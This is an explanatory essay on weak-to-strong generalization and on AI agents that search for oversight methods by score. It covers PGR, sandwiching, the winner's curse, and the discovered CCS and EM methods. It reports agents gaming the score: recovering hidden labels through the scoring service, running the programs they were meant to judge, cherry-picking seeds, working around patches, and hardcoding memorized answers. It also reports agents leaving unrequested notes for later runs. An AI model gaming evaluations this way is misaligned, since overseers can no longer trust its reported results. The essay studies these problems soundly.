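# Score-maximizing search versus understanding why an oversight method works

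## Weak supervision, hidden labels and what counts as an explanation

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable AI model learns from a less capable model's answers and often becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers study this effect as a small-scale version of a problem in AI safety, in which people must supervise systems whose work they cannot check. In 2026, some of them began using AI systems to do this research. These systems try many training methods and keep those that raise a numerical score. Such a search can find a method that scores very well without showing why it works, and researchers disagree about how far to trust such a method.

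Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This depends on raters being able to tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could say with confidence whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. Training would still use the ratings, but some would be wrong in ways nobody could identify.

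A strong model trained on flawed labels may copy them, flaws included, which is what training rewards. Or it may learn from the labels what the task is, then do it with abilities it acquired during pretraining on a huge body of text. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation, and it requires much less from the supervisor than teaching a new ability. Burns and colleagues hope to rely on elicitation. A model that can write complicated code presumably also has some internal grasp of whether the code follows the instructions, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge.

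### A small model in the supervisor's place

Nobody can yet run the full experiment, which would need a model beyond human checking and also some way to check it. The OpenAI team replaced the human supervisor with a small model. For any task that has a dataset and a measure of performance, their design has three steps:

1. **Make a weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task). The small model then labels a fresh set of examples, and those predictions, errors included, are the weak labels.
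2. **Train a strong student.** They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels and measure its accuracy.
3. **Train a ceiling student.** They fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy stands for what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

A small supervisor model makes mistakes on the examples that are hard for it, so its errors follow patterns that a student model can learn.

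The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the ceiling student 80%, the gap is 20 points. A student at 64.6% has covered 4.6 of those points, for a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. A student at 79.4% has covered 19.4 of them, for a PGR of 0.97. A student that equals its supervisor gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. The accuracies here are invented, but the scores of 0.23 and 0.97 come from the April 2026 experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The best score was 0.23 for two researchers working by hand and 0.97 for a team of AI agents.

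One point of accuracy, which might be sampling noise, changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.25 when the gap is 4 points. The PGR also depends on the choice of floor. Peter Hase, a language-model researcher, ran a related experiment in which models learn from correct answers to easy questions and then face hard ones. His floor was the large model answering with no supervision, and he told Filan, in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, that pretrained models sometimes do better that way than laypeople do. Suppose the large model in the example already gets 70% with no labels. A student at 75% still has a PGR of 0.75, but it has covered only half the distance from Hase's floor to the ceiling. The PGR can therefore be high even when the weak supervision contributed rather little.

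Burns and colleagues tested the design on models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. In this task the model predicts which of several answers a person would prefer, and the PGR was roughly 10% and almost never above 20%.

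### Sandwiching: people in the supervisor's place

A small model is a crude stand-in for a person because it labels each example once and cannot question the student or try another approach. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that keeps people in the supervisor's role, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a protocol. The design is called sandwiching because the model is more capable at the task than the non-experts and less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. In Cotra's example, people without clinical training must get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

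The protocol has two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then judge whether that conviction was justified. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and start again. They want a technique that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

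Bowman and colleagues tried a relaxed version with a chat assistant that often made mistakes. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, participants working alone got 57% right, the assistant with its best automatic prompting got 66%, and participants who could talk to the assistant got 75%. On questions about a long story, with a five-minute limit, the three scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. The samples were small, with four people per task and 100 questions per condition. The four don't include one participant in each group whom the researchers removed for outperforming the model without help, since that person hardly counted as a non-expert.

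Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after each question. The researchers concede that this removes one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is recognizing when a method has become reliable enough to use. On 84 of the exam questions, the participants' pooled vote, made with the assistant's help, reached the maximum confidence of 99% but was right 81% of the time. Without an answer key, the participants would not have known that their accuracy was lower than their confidence.

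### Why hidden labels suit a search, and where they run out

In both designs, researchers have the correct answers but never train the student on them. They use these hidden labels to score a method. Hase describes this as using "hard test questions that we secretly know the label to" instead of questions that people really cannot answer.

Hidden labels make it possible to score an open-ended research problem with a number. Any training method yields predictions, which the evaluator compares with the hidden labels to compute a PGR. Nobody has to judge whether the idea behind the method was sensible. No human labellers take part, so results come back fast, and the design works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key. This suits a research agent, an AI system that proposes methods, runs experiments and reads the results without step-by-step human direction. The essay *Can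 we safely automate alignment research* ranks "number-go-up" tasks as easier to evaluate than conceptual work, where the main check is that people think about it. *Automation collapse* proposes sandwiching experiments as one way to score safety algorithms that AI systems write. Wen and colleagues, who call such problems "outcome-gradable", removed the labels from their agents' workspace and left a remote service that takes predictions and returns a PGR. Score search requires only this service, because the agent can repeatedly propose a method, read its score and keep what raises it.

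The labels are only partly hidden, though. Every score depends on them, so a designer who sees enough scores learns something about them. This was already true when the designers were human. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct labels many times while refining their methods, and as a precaution they set aside their largest model and about half of the language datasets until the end. They also found that students began to overfit to the supervisor's errors before finishing a single pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked gave markedly better results, but they call this cheating because nobody could find that point without the labels. Hase considers any reliance on early stopping a weakness in principle. If the right answer emerges only after exactly the right amount of training, the weak labels do not determine it, and something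 else must determine when to stop.

The experiments stand in for a case where there are no hidden labels. All three terms of the PGR formula (the student's score, the floor and the ceiling) are accuracies against correct answers, so a researcher cannot compute any of them in that case. Researchers who choose a method for its PGR therefore have to use it there without being able to measure its PGR.

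The stand-in may also be easier than the real problem, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues give. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make human errors easy to copy, whereas today's large models seem to have trouble copying the errors of small ones. The test tasks also probably appear in some form in the pretraining text, which would make the relevant ability easier for the supervisor to draw out. Either could make present scores too optimistic. The conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses the second concern. It reports that when an old image classifier supervised newer vision models that had never seen a classification label, the newer models still recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap.

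### Four things to know about a method

If the score does not carry over to the case without labels, any confidence a researcher has in that case must come from knowledge about the method. That knowledge can concern its score, its components, the process behind its gain, or the conditions under which the gain must appear. The auxiliary confidence loss, a technique from the same paper, shows how much these kinds of knowledge can differ. It adds a term to the student's training that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels.

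With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. That result alone is a reason to expect a similar gain from similar models on similar data. A transfer test, which applies the method to data or models not used to find it, can extend that expectation one new case at a time.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much of the result depended on it. This is easy for the confidence loss, because the baseline, plain fine-tuning, is the same method without the extra term. A method with a dozen parts needs at least a dozen comparisons, and more if the parts interact. An ablation shows which parts produce the gain but not why, because removing a useful part lowers the score whether that part was drawing out the student's knowledge or exploiting a quirk of the dataset.

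A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which signal or process makes a method work, specific enough to predict where the method will fail. For the confidence loss, the natural hypothesis is that the student stops imitating its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor agreed, and found that the loss reduced agreement mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the language tasks had only two possible answers. A student that disagrees with a mistaken supervisor is therefore automatically right, so lower agreement on those examples is largely the same result as the accuracy gain. Hase's group ran a more informative kind of test on their own method. If easy questions help only by putting a model into a truthful frame, then trivial facts, such as the usual colour of the sky, should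 help just as much. By Hase's rough estimate, trivial facts produced about half of the effect, which leaves a good part to be explained by something else, perhaps a cue about the subject.

The confidence loss has some known failures. It does slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, and it can do harm when supervisor and student are close in ability. A theorem can establish when success is guaranteed, which a list of observed failures cannot. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about a task with numerical outputs, the student must beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Such a result applies wherever its assumptions hold, even without labels, but finding out whether they hold is then the difficulty.

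Researchers disagree about how many of the four they need. Burns and colleagues hold that strong benchmark results will not be enough for high-stakes uses, and that people must understand precisely when and why a method works. Wen and colleagues give more weight to outcomes and to tests on entirely new datasets. They doubt that a search needs good taste in ideas if it tries enough different ones, but they also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people find hard to verify.

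## What a high score after a long search shows

Nine research agents, all copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, achieved the PGR of 0.97 in the April 2026 experiment. Wen and colleagues gave every agent an isolated workspace, helper code for training and running models, and working versions of several earlier methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. Nobody prescribed a procedure or limited how often an agent could send predictions to the scoring service.

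The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The team chose this pair because the gap between them was wide, the small model still did better than chance, and a fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The agents searched on a task of predicting which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. The training questions came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined unseen questions from both with questions from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so that the score would also reflect less familiar data.

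For comparison, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods. One trains the student on all the weak labels, and another trains it only on those the supervisor was confident about. The third, unsupervised elicitation, relies on the strong model's own outputs instead of outside labels. In the fourth, critic training, the strong model learns to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

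Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents had. The people also only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with the people's code. The result is good evidence that $18,000 of searching can beat a week of ordinary tuning on this score, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent is a better researcher than a person.

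### Starting directions and complexity

Nine agents that share a forum may all end up working on the same idea. To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran two teams of nine. They gave each agent on one team its own deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (techniques for reading a model's internal states) or reweighting the training data, and gave the other team no directions. Claude sorted every proposed idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers computed the entropy of the mix, which is high when agents spread over many families and zero when they all work in one. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Its score rose more slowly and ended lower than the directed team's.

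Without hints from people, the agents still ended at almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary of the experiment. Three times the baseline of 0.23 is 0.69, so up to about three-fifths of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 needed no hints. In earlier development runs, more detailed guidance made results worse. The agents did badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or work through a list of specific ideas written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and an agent committed to one kept working on it after early results were bad. Wen and colleagues did not test these two findings at full scale.

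Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". That seems too strong. People also built the datasets, decided what the score would measure, patched the scoring environment when agents found ways around it, and threw out entries that relied on cheating. Without that last step in particular, the headline number would be hard to interpret.

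A long search might also raise its score by adding tricks until the method works on only one dataset. Wen and colleagues looked for this by tracking lines of code, lines of pseudocode, and a complexity rating that Claude gave to the code. All three rose with the PGR early in the search. Later the PGR kept climbing while complexity stayed almost flat, and the researchers report that the agents usually ran ablations and removed the parts that had no effect. This is evidence against a buildup of tricks but doesn't rule out overfitting in general, because a luckier random seed or a better-tuned threshold can raise a score without adding code.

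### Raising the score without solving the problem

Wen and colleagues had tried to make their data hard to exploit. In their coding task, where the student judges whether a program is correct, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They also collected the programs from many language models, so that no single model's style would give the answer away. Agents grouped the programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also wrote tests, ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and read off the results. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it every time.

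These tricks bypass the weak supervisor, and running the program bypasses the student as well. The resulting PGR correctly measures accuracy on the dataset but is not evidence about weak supervision. Testing on a different kind of data, the usual check for such shortcuts, failed here because high-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test questions from other sources or harder levels. The team therefore ran the search on the chat data, which offered fewer shortcuts, and kept the other two tasks for testing finished methods.

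Some tricks rely on the scoring service, so a cleaner dataset does not stop them. In the most extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run), used the highest-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. Agents also used the scoring service to recover some of the hidden labels.

The authors had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of searching. Under any looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic states that its researchers detected and disqualified these entries and that the results stand. That is plausible for the tricks they found, but because the researchers foresaw none of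 them, they cannot be sure they noticed them all.

The authors write of their scoring that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Machine learning researchers use a validation set while they are still making choices, and a test set only once, after the last choice, to measure how good the result is. In this experiment, the search used the test questions at every step.

### How much luck adds to the best of many

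Even an honest agent benefits from repeated scoring. If many methods receive slightly noisy scores and a researcher keeps the method with the highest score, that method probably had some luck, so its score probably overstates how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of public rankings of language models, proves that the highest of N independent scores is higher on average than a single score whenever the scores contain any noise. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at or below x. The highest of the N scores is at or below x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. This is never larger than F(x), so high values are more likely for the highest score than for any single one, which raises its average.

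How far above depends on the number of tries. For normally distributed noise, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give this formula for the expected lead of the best of n draws, in standard deviations:

lead ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If 150 methods are all equally good, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.65 standard errors better than it is. The natural logarithm of 150 is 5.011, and the logarithm of that is 1.612, so the bracket comes to 1.275 and its fourth power is about 2.65. A separate polynomial fit in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the same value. The exact number of methods matters little because the overestimate grows slowly, from 1.54 standard errors for ten methods to 3.24 for a thousand and 3.86 for ten thousand.

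Converting this to PGR requires the standard error of a score, which Wen and colleagues do not report. The earlier invented case, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose both figures are known exactly and the test has 2,000 questions. For a student whose true accuracy is 64.6% (a PGR of 0.23), the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.646 × 0.354 / 2,000), or about 1.07 percentage points, which is 0.053 in PGR. The highest measured PGR among 150 such students would on average be 0.23 + 2.65 × 0.053, or about 0.37.

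That is a large increase for no real improvement, but it leaves most of the rise unexplained. To get from 0.23 to 0.97 by luck, the winner would need a lead of 0.74, which is about 14 standard errors in this example, and no feasible number of independent tries would produce one. For a typical winner among 150 to show 0.97, the standard error would have to be about 0.28 in PGR, which corresponds to a test of roughly 73 questions. A test set drawn from four public collections is very unlikely to be that small. The calculation omits noise from chance differences between training runs, but even if that noise doubled the standard error, the winner's expected score would be about 0.51.

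The assumption that all the methods are equally good makes luck look more important than it usually is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the more general case. If true quality varies between methods with standard deviation s, and independent noise has standard deviation e, the winner's expected overstatement is

overstatement = e² / (s² + e²) × √(s² + e²) × lead

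where the lead is the same quantity as before. With e = 0.05 and no real differences (s = 0), the overstatement for 150 methods is 0.13. With the same noise and real differences of s = 0.2, it falls to 0.03, because a method that wins a contest between very unequal methods usually wins on merit. The April search looks more like the unequal case. Wen and colleagues describe several methods from different directions, and the weakest of them scored 0.62, so the gain over 0.23 does not rest on a single lucky entry.

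Luck can explain small differences between the top scores. In the example above, methods scoring 0.97 and 0.93 differ by less than one standard error, so a search that keeps the higher score is choosing between them almost at random. The last small gains in a long search may also be luck. The human baseline of 0.23 is also slightly inflated, because it was the best of several attempts.

### When each choice builds on the last

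The calculation also assumes that the methods are independent of one another. In a real search, each new method starts from the current winner and is tested on the same questions, so an early lucky gain can stay in the score for the rest of the run. The formula then no longer applies, and the size of the effect has to be measured experimentally.

Hu and Tang ran such experiments on a simpler kind of search. A small Qwen model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for a task, four rewrites at a time, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They also tested the results on 600 questions not used in the selection. In their main study, whose hypotheses they wrote down beforehand, the final score exceeded accuracy on the unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the search reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. On Banking77, a task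 of sorting bank customers' queries, the score in searches with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

Most rewrites in these searches did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped a great deal, but in runs where the researchers scored every candidate on questions the search had not used, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. When good changes are rare, a larger share of the apparent improvements are harmful changes that scored well by chance. This happens when a search starts from an already competent method. When a search with a newer Qwen model and 16 questions restarted from a good instruction, the reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0.

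Making the search more cautious did not help much. Hu and Tang tried requiring a statistically significant improvement, confirming each winner on a second half of the questions, and adjusting the threshold based on earlier pilot runs. None of these rules reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher. The significance test did worst on TREC, a question-sorting task, where it discarded much of the available improvement along with the lucky gains. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 fresh questions did help. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many gains researchers look for, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

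These searches changed only instructions, while the April agents changed whole training procedures, so the figures do not carry over directly. As a rough guide, an excess of 1 to 5 points on a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling would add 0.05 to 0.25 to PGR, well short of 0.74. An agent with unlimited submissions could produce a larger excess than Hu and Tang's models did, particularly if it selects seeds over many generations. The better reason to think the April result is more than fitted noise is that the best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics questions that played no part in the search for it, which luck on one set of chat questions cannot produce.

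A stricter design keeps the final score out of the search. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) studies agents that try to improve machine-learning models for scientific tasks. The agent has twelve hours and eight high-end processors, and its workspace contains no test data. It must check its ideas on training data, or on validation data if there is any, and the operator runs the final evaluation after the agent stops. Weak-to-strong research cannot copy this design unchanged, because the agent has no correct training labels to check its ideas against. The research would need two sets of hidden labels, one that the scoring service uses during the search and another that nobody uses until the end.

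### Two coding agents and the same score

Luck and exploitation are hard to separate from real progress when the method is an elaborate training procedure. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (July 2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues made this easier by choosing a task in which memorized answers are visible in the finished code. They worked on an app that checks people's memorization of the Quran. Given an error-prone transcript, the program must identify which verses a person recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that are not recitation. The score adds up these three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

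The researchers ran two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the task three times each. Every run began with the same instructions and nearly empty file and lasted at most 30 experiments or one hour. The agent kept a change if it improved the score on a fixed set of 258 recordings. There was no separate test set, and when the program got a recording wrong, the error report included the correct verse numbers.

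All six runs independently found the same general algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. It declined to write special cases for individual recordings and described the remaining errors as structurally impossible to fix. Codex was only modestly ahead at that point, but it continued and improved its average to 0.007. Much of its final lead came from writing answers into the program. For example, one solution contained an entry that matched a single garbled transcript and returned that recording's verse. Verse numbers in this dataset have six digits, so the researchers could count them mechanically. They found 19, 39 and 41 in the three Codex programs and none in Claude Code's.

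Nothing in the instructions prohibited this. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Codex had written a program ten times better.

For a second study, the researchers set aside 107 of the recordings and let the agents optimize on the other 151. They told both agents that the held-out recordings existed and that memorizing answers would not transfer to them. The error reports no longer included the correct verses, and each run took place in a fresh copy of the project with no trace of other runs. The researchers isolated the runs because, in an early attempt, a Codex run had read a Claude run's unfinished solution through the shared version history, and Claude runs had twice saved unrequested notes for future runs. They discarded the contaminated attempts and started again.

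| Average over three runs (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, recordings used in the search | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, recordings used in the search | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings, verse detection and splitting only | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Second study, held-out recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |

No program in the second study contained memorized verse numbers. On the core task of detecting and splitting verses, Codex did better than Claude Code on the held-out recordings and was more consistent from run to run. Its full score was worse only because one Codex program accepted a recording that was not recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so that error added 0.5 to the run's score.

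This surprised the researchers, who had expected from the first study that Codex's work would not transfer. They correctly predicted that Codex would show the larger drop between the two sets of recordings, but about 0.17 of its average drop of 0.23 came from that one mistake. Without it, the drop would have been about 0.06, close to Claude Code's 0.05. The agents' best program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings and has since replaced the app's hand-built software, which scored 0.760. The comparison is rough because the old software was not designed for this score. Still, a search that seemed to reward memorization also produced a sound algorithm, and the researchers could not tell from the first study's score how much of each there was.

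Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once, so their experiment cannot show what telling the agents about the held-out set did by itself. Two of the other changes made memorization pointless or impossible, since remembered answers could not help on unseen recordings and the error reports no longer supplied any answers to remember. Their conclusion says that memorization vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure", which is less careful than their own analysis. They propose a follow-up that would vary only what the agents are told. The study also tested only one version of each agent, with three runs each, so it cannot establish that Claude Code is generally restrained or Codex generally greedy.

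## What the discovered methods do and where they transfer

Wen and colleagues published steps and pseudocode for five of the discovered methods, which had PGRs of 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62 on the chat task. All five try to handle the fact that many weak labels are wrong and the student has no correct labels to show which ones. The two highest-scoring methods rely heavily on what the strong model already represents, while the other three mostly adjust how much each weak label counts. The write-up gives no results from the agents' ablations, so any hypothesis about how one of these methods works has to come from reading its steps.

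### A probe for what the strong model already represents

The 0.93 method begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Collin Burns, the first author, later also led the paper on weak-to-strong generalization. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. CCS searches those numbers for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, and it does so without labels:

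1. **Write contrast pairs.** Each yes-or-no question appears twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false.
2. **Remove the obvious difference.** The two versions end in different words, which the hidden states reflect strongly. Subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", takes most of that out.
3. **Train a probe.** A probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability, here the probability that the statement is true.

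If p⁺ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, training minimizes

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, which is needed because a probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

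On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own calibrated answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Prompts that began with a series of wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%, so at least in that case, the hidden states held better information than the output.

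A probe that labels every truth false and every falsehood true also has a loss of zero, so the loss can't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues chose whichever interpretation scored better on the test set, which requires correct labels. The loss also doesn't single out truth, because Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can have a loss of zero.

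For the chat task, the agents' method makes contrast pairs by swapping the order of the two replies. If reply A is better than reply B, it should still be better when B comes first. The full method then runs as follows, starting from 16 different random seeds:

1. **Find a direction.** It trains a CCS probe on every layer of the strong model and keeps the layer with the lowest loss. It sets the probe's sign so that the probe agrees with the weak labels on a majority of examples.
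2. **Weight the examples.** Where probe and weak label agree, the example's weight is the higher of their two confidences. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number.
3. **Warm up the student.** The student trains for one pass on examples sampled by weight, in both reply orders, with the supervisor's probabilities as targets.
4. **Refine without labels.** An evolution strategy makes a small random change to the student's adjustable weights, tries the opposite change as well, and moves the weights towards whichever did better on 200 unlabelled training examples.
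5. **Average.** Each of the 16 students judges every test pair in both orders. The method discards the most extreme 15% of predictions at each end and averages the rest.

"Better" in the fourth step means that the student is confident and gives the same verdict in both orders:

fitness = average of (1 − |p_orig − (1 − p_swap)|) × |2p_orig − 1|

Here p_orig is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and p_swap is the same probability after the replies are swapped. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 has a fitness of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that favours whichever reply comes first, giving 0.9 both times, has a fitness of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The refinement therefore removes order bias, which probably improves accuracy. But a student that gives 0.1 and then 0.9 also gets 0.8, whichever reply is better, and so could a student that always picks the longer reply. The evolution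 strategy can make a student consistent, but whether the student is consistently right depends on what it learned in the warm-up.

The natural hypothesis is that the strong model already represents which reply people would prefer, that this is the most prominent difference between the swapped pairs, and that the weak supervisor's mistakes are mostly unrelated to it. If so, the method should fail where some other property is more prominent. The method may also fail where one answer is much more common than the other. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that the original CCS experiments all used balanced data and reports that imbalance can hurt CCS. Shuffling the order of replies restores the balance in paired comparisons, but when checking a set of programs, nobody knows in advance what share is correct. Wen and colleagues balanced their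 coding data at every level of difficulty, so their tests would not have revealed this problem.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well, with 30 random starts per dataset. With the confidence term alone, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With the consistency term alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%, and it stayed below 80% even when they ruled out the trivial answer of 0.5 by other means. So the confidence term also pushes the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, a role its inventors did not give as the reason for including it. In contrast pairs, the difference between true and false is often one of these directions. CCS seems to work on those datasets more because truth is prominent in the hidden states than because of the logic of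 negation.

The agents' method could be tested in the same way. One ablation would replace the CCS probe with the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most. Farquhar and colleagues note that this simpler choice is about 97–98% as effective as CCS on the original CCS datasets. Another ablation would skip the evolution strategy. A fair baseline would also need the same 16 runs and the same two reply orders at test time, because averaging removes random errors and order bias from any student, including one trained directly on the weak labels. Without that comparison, an unknown part of the 0.93 could come from averaging.

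### Correcting weak labels with Bayes' rule

EM Posterior, the method that scored 0.78, tries to correct the weak labels before the student learns from them. It treats the weak supervisor as what communication theory calls a noisy channel, which takes in the true label and outputs a label that is sometimes wrong. If we know how often the channel gets a label wrong and have some independent estimate of the true label, we can compute how likely each weak label is to be right.

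The independent estimate comes from the strong model before fine-tuning. The method asks the model which of two replies, A or B, is better, with several wordings of the question and both reply orders (three wordings and two orders give six answers). For each answer, it records the margin log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive when the model favours A. Together, the margins give a prior probability that A is better, computed without the weak label.

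To estimate the channel, the method uses four features of each example: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between wordings, and whether they point the same way as the weak label. From these it predicts two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the supervisor says A when A is better, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it says A when B is better. Nobody has the correct labels, so the method cannot count errors directly. It uses the fact that, with a prior π for A, the supervisor should say A with probability

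P(weak label is A) = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

and picks the rates that make the observed weak labels most likely. Where the prior is close to 1, the share of A labels reveals the TPR, and where it is close to 0, the FPR. In effect, the strong model's untrained opinion serves as the answer key for grading the weak supervisor.

Suppose the weak label says A, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance. On examples like this one, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, so the TPR is 0.6 and the FPR is 0.4. By Bayes' rule,

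P(A is better | weak label is A) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

The corrected label is B, with a probability of 73%. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time on such examples, the weak label would have a probability of 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69 and would be kept. With equal error rates in both directions, a weak label is kept only if the supervisor's accuracy on that kind of example is higher than the strong model's confidence in the opposite answer, here 80%. If the supervisor is no better than a coin flip, the result equals the prior.

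The method then makes the confident corrected probabilities sharper and the uncertain ones softer, and trains the student on the result. It uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the channel, and the new estimate to produce new labels. It runs this loop twice. The general procedure, called expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between estimating something hidden, such as the true labels, and refitting a model to that estimate.

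EM Posterior should work when the strong model's untrained answers are informative and its mistakes differ from the supervisor's. It should do little when those answers are close to 50/50, and it should do harm when they are confidently and systematically wrong. For example, if the strong model overrates long replies and the supervisor does not, the fit will assign the supervisor low reliability on long replies and overturn correct labels. Another round is unlikely to fix this, because the student that supplies the new predictions was trained on the overturned labels.

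One ablation would train the student on the prior alone, without the weak labels. The gap between that student and the full method would show how much the weak supervisor contributes. Giving every example the same two error rates would show whether the four features help. The fourth feature needs a separate test because the method computes it partly from the weak label, which the channel is supposed to predict. It could therefore improve the fit without providing any information about the supervisor's reliability.

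### Three ways of sorting the weak labels

Overlap Density (PGR 0.75) trains the student on the half of the examples with the highest combined score on four criteria, taking equal numbers from each class. It represents each example by an embedding, a list of numbers from inside the strong model, so that examples the model treats as similar lie close together. An example scores higher if a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict its weak label from the embedding, if its nearest neighbours have the same weak label, if it lies in a crowded region, and if the supervisor was fairly but not extremely confident (around 89%).

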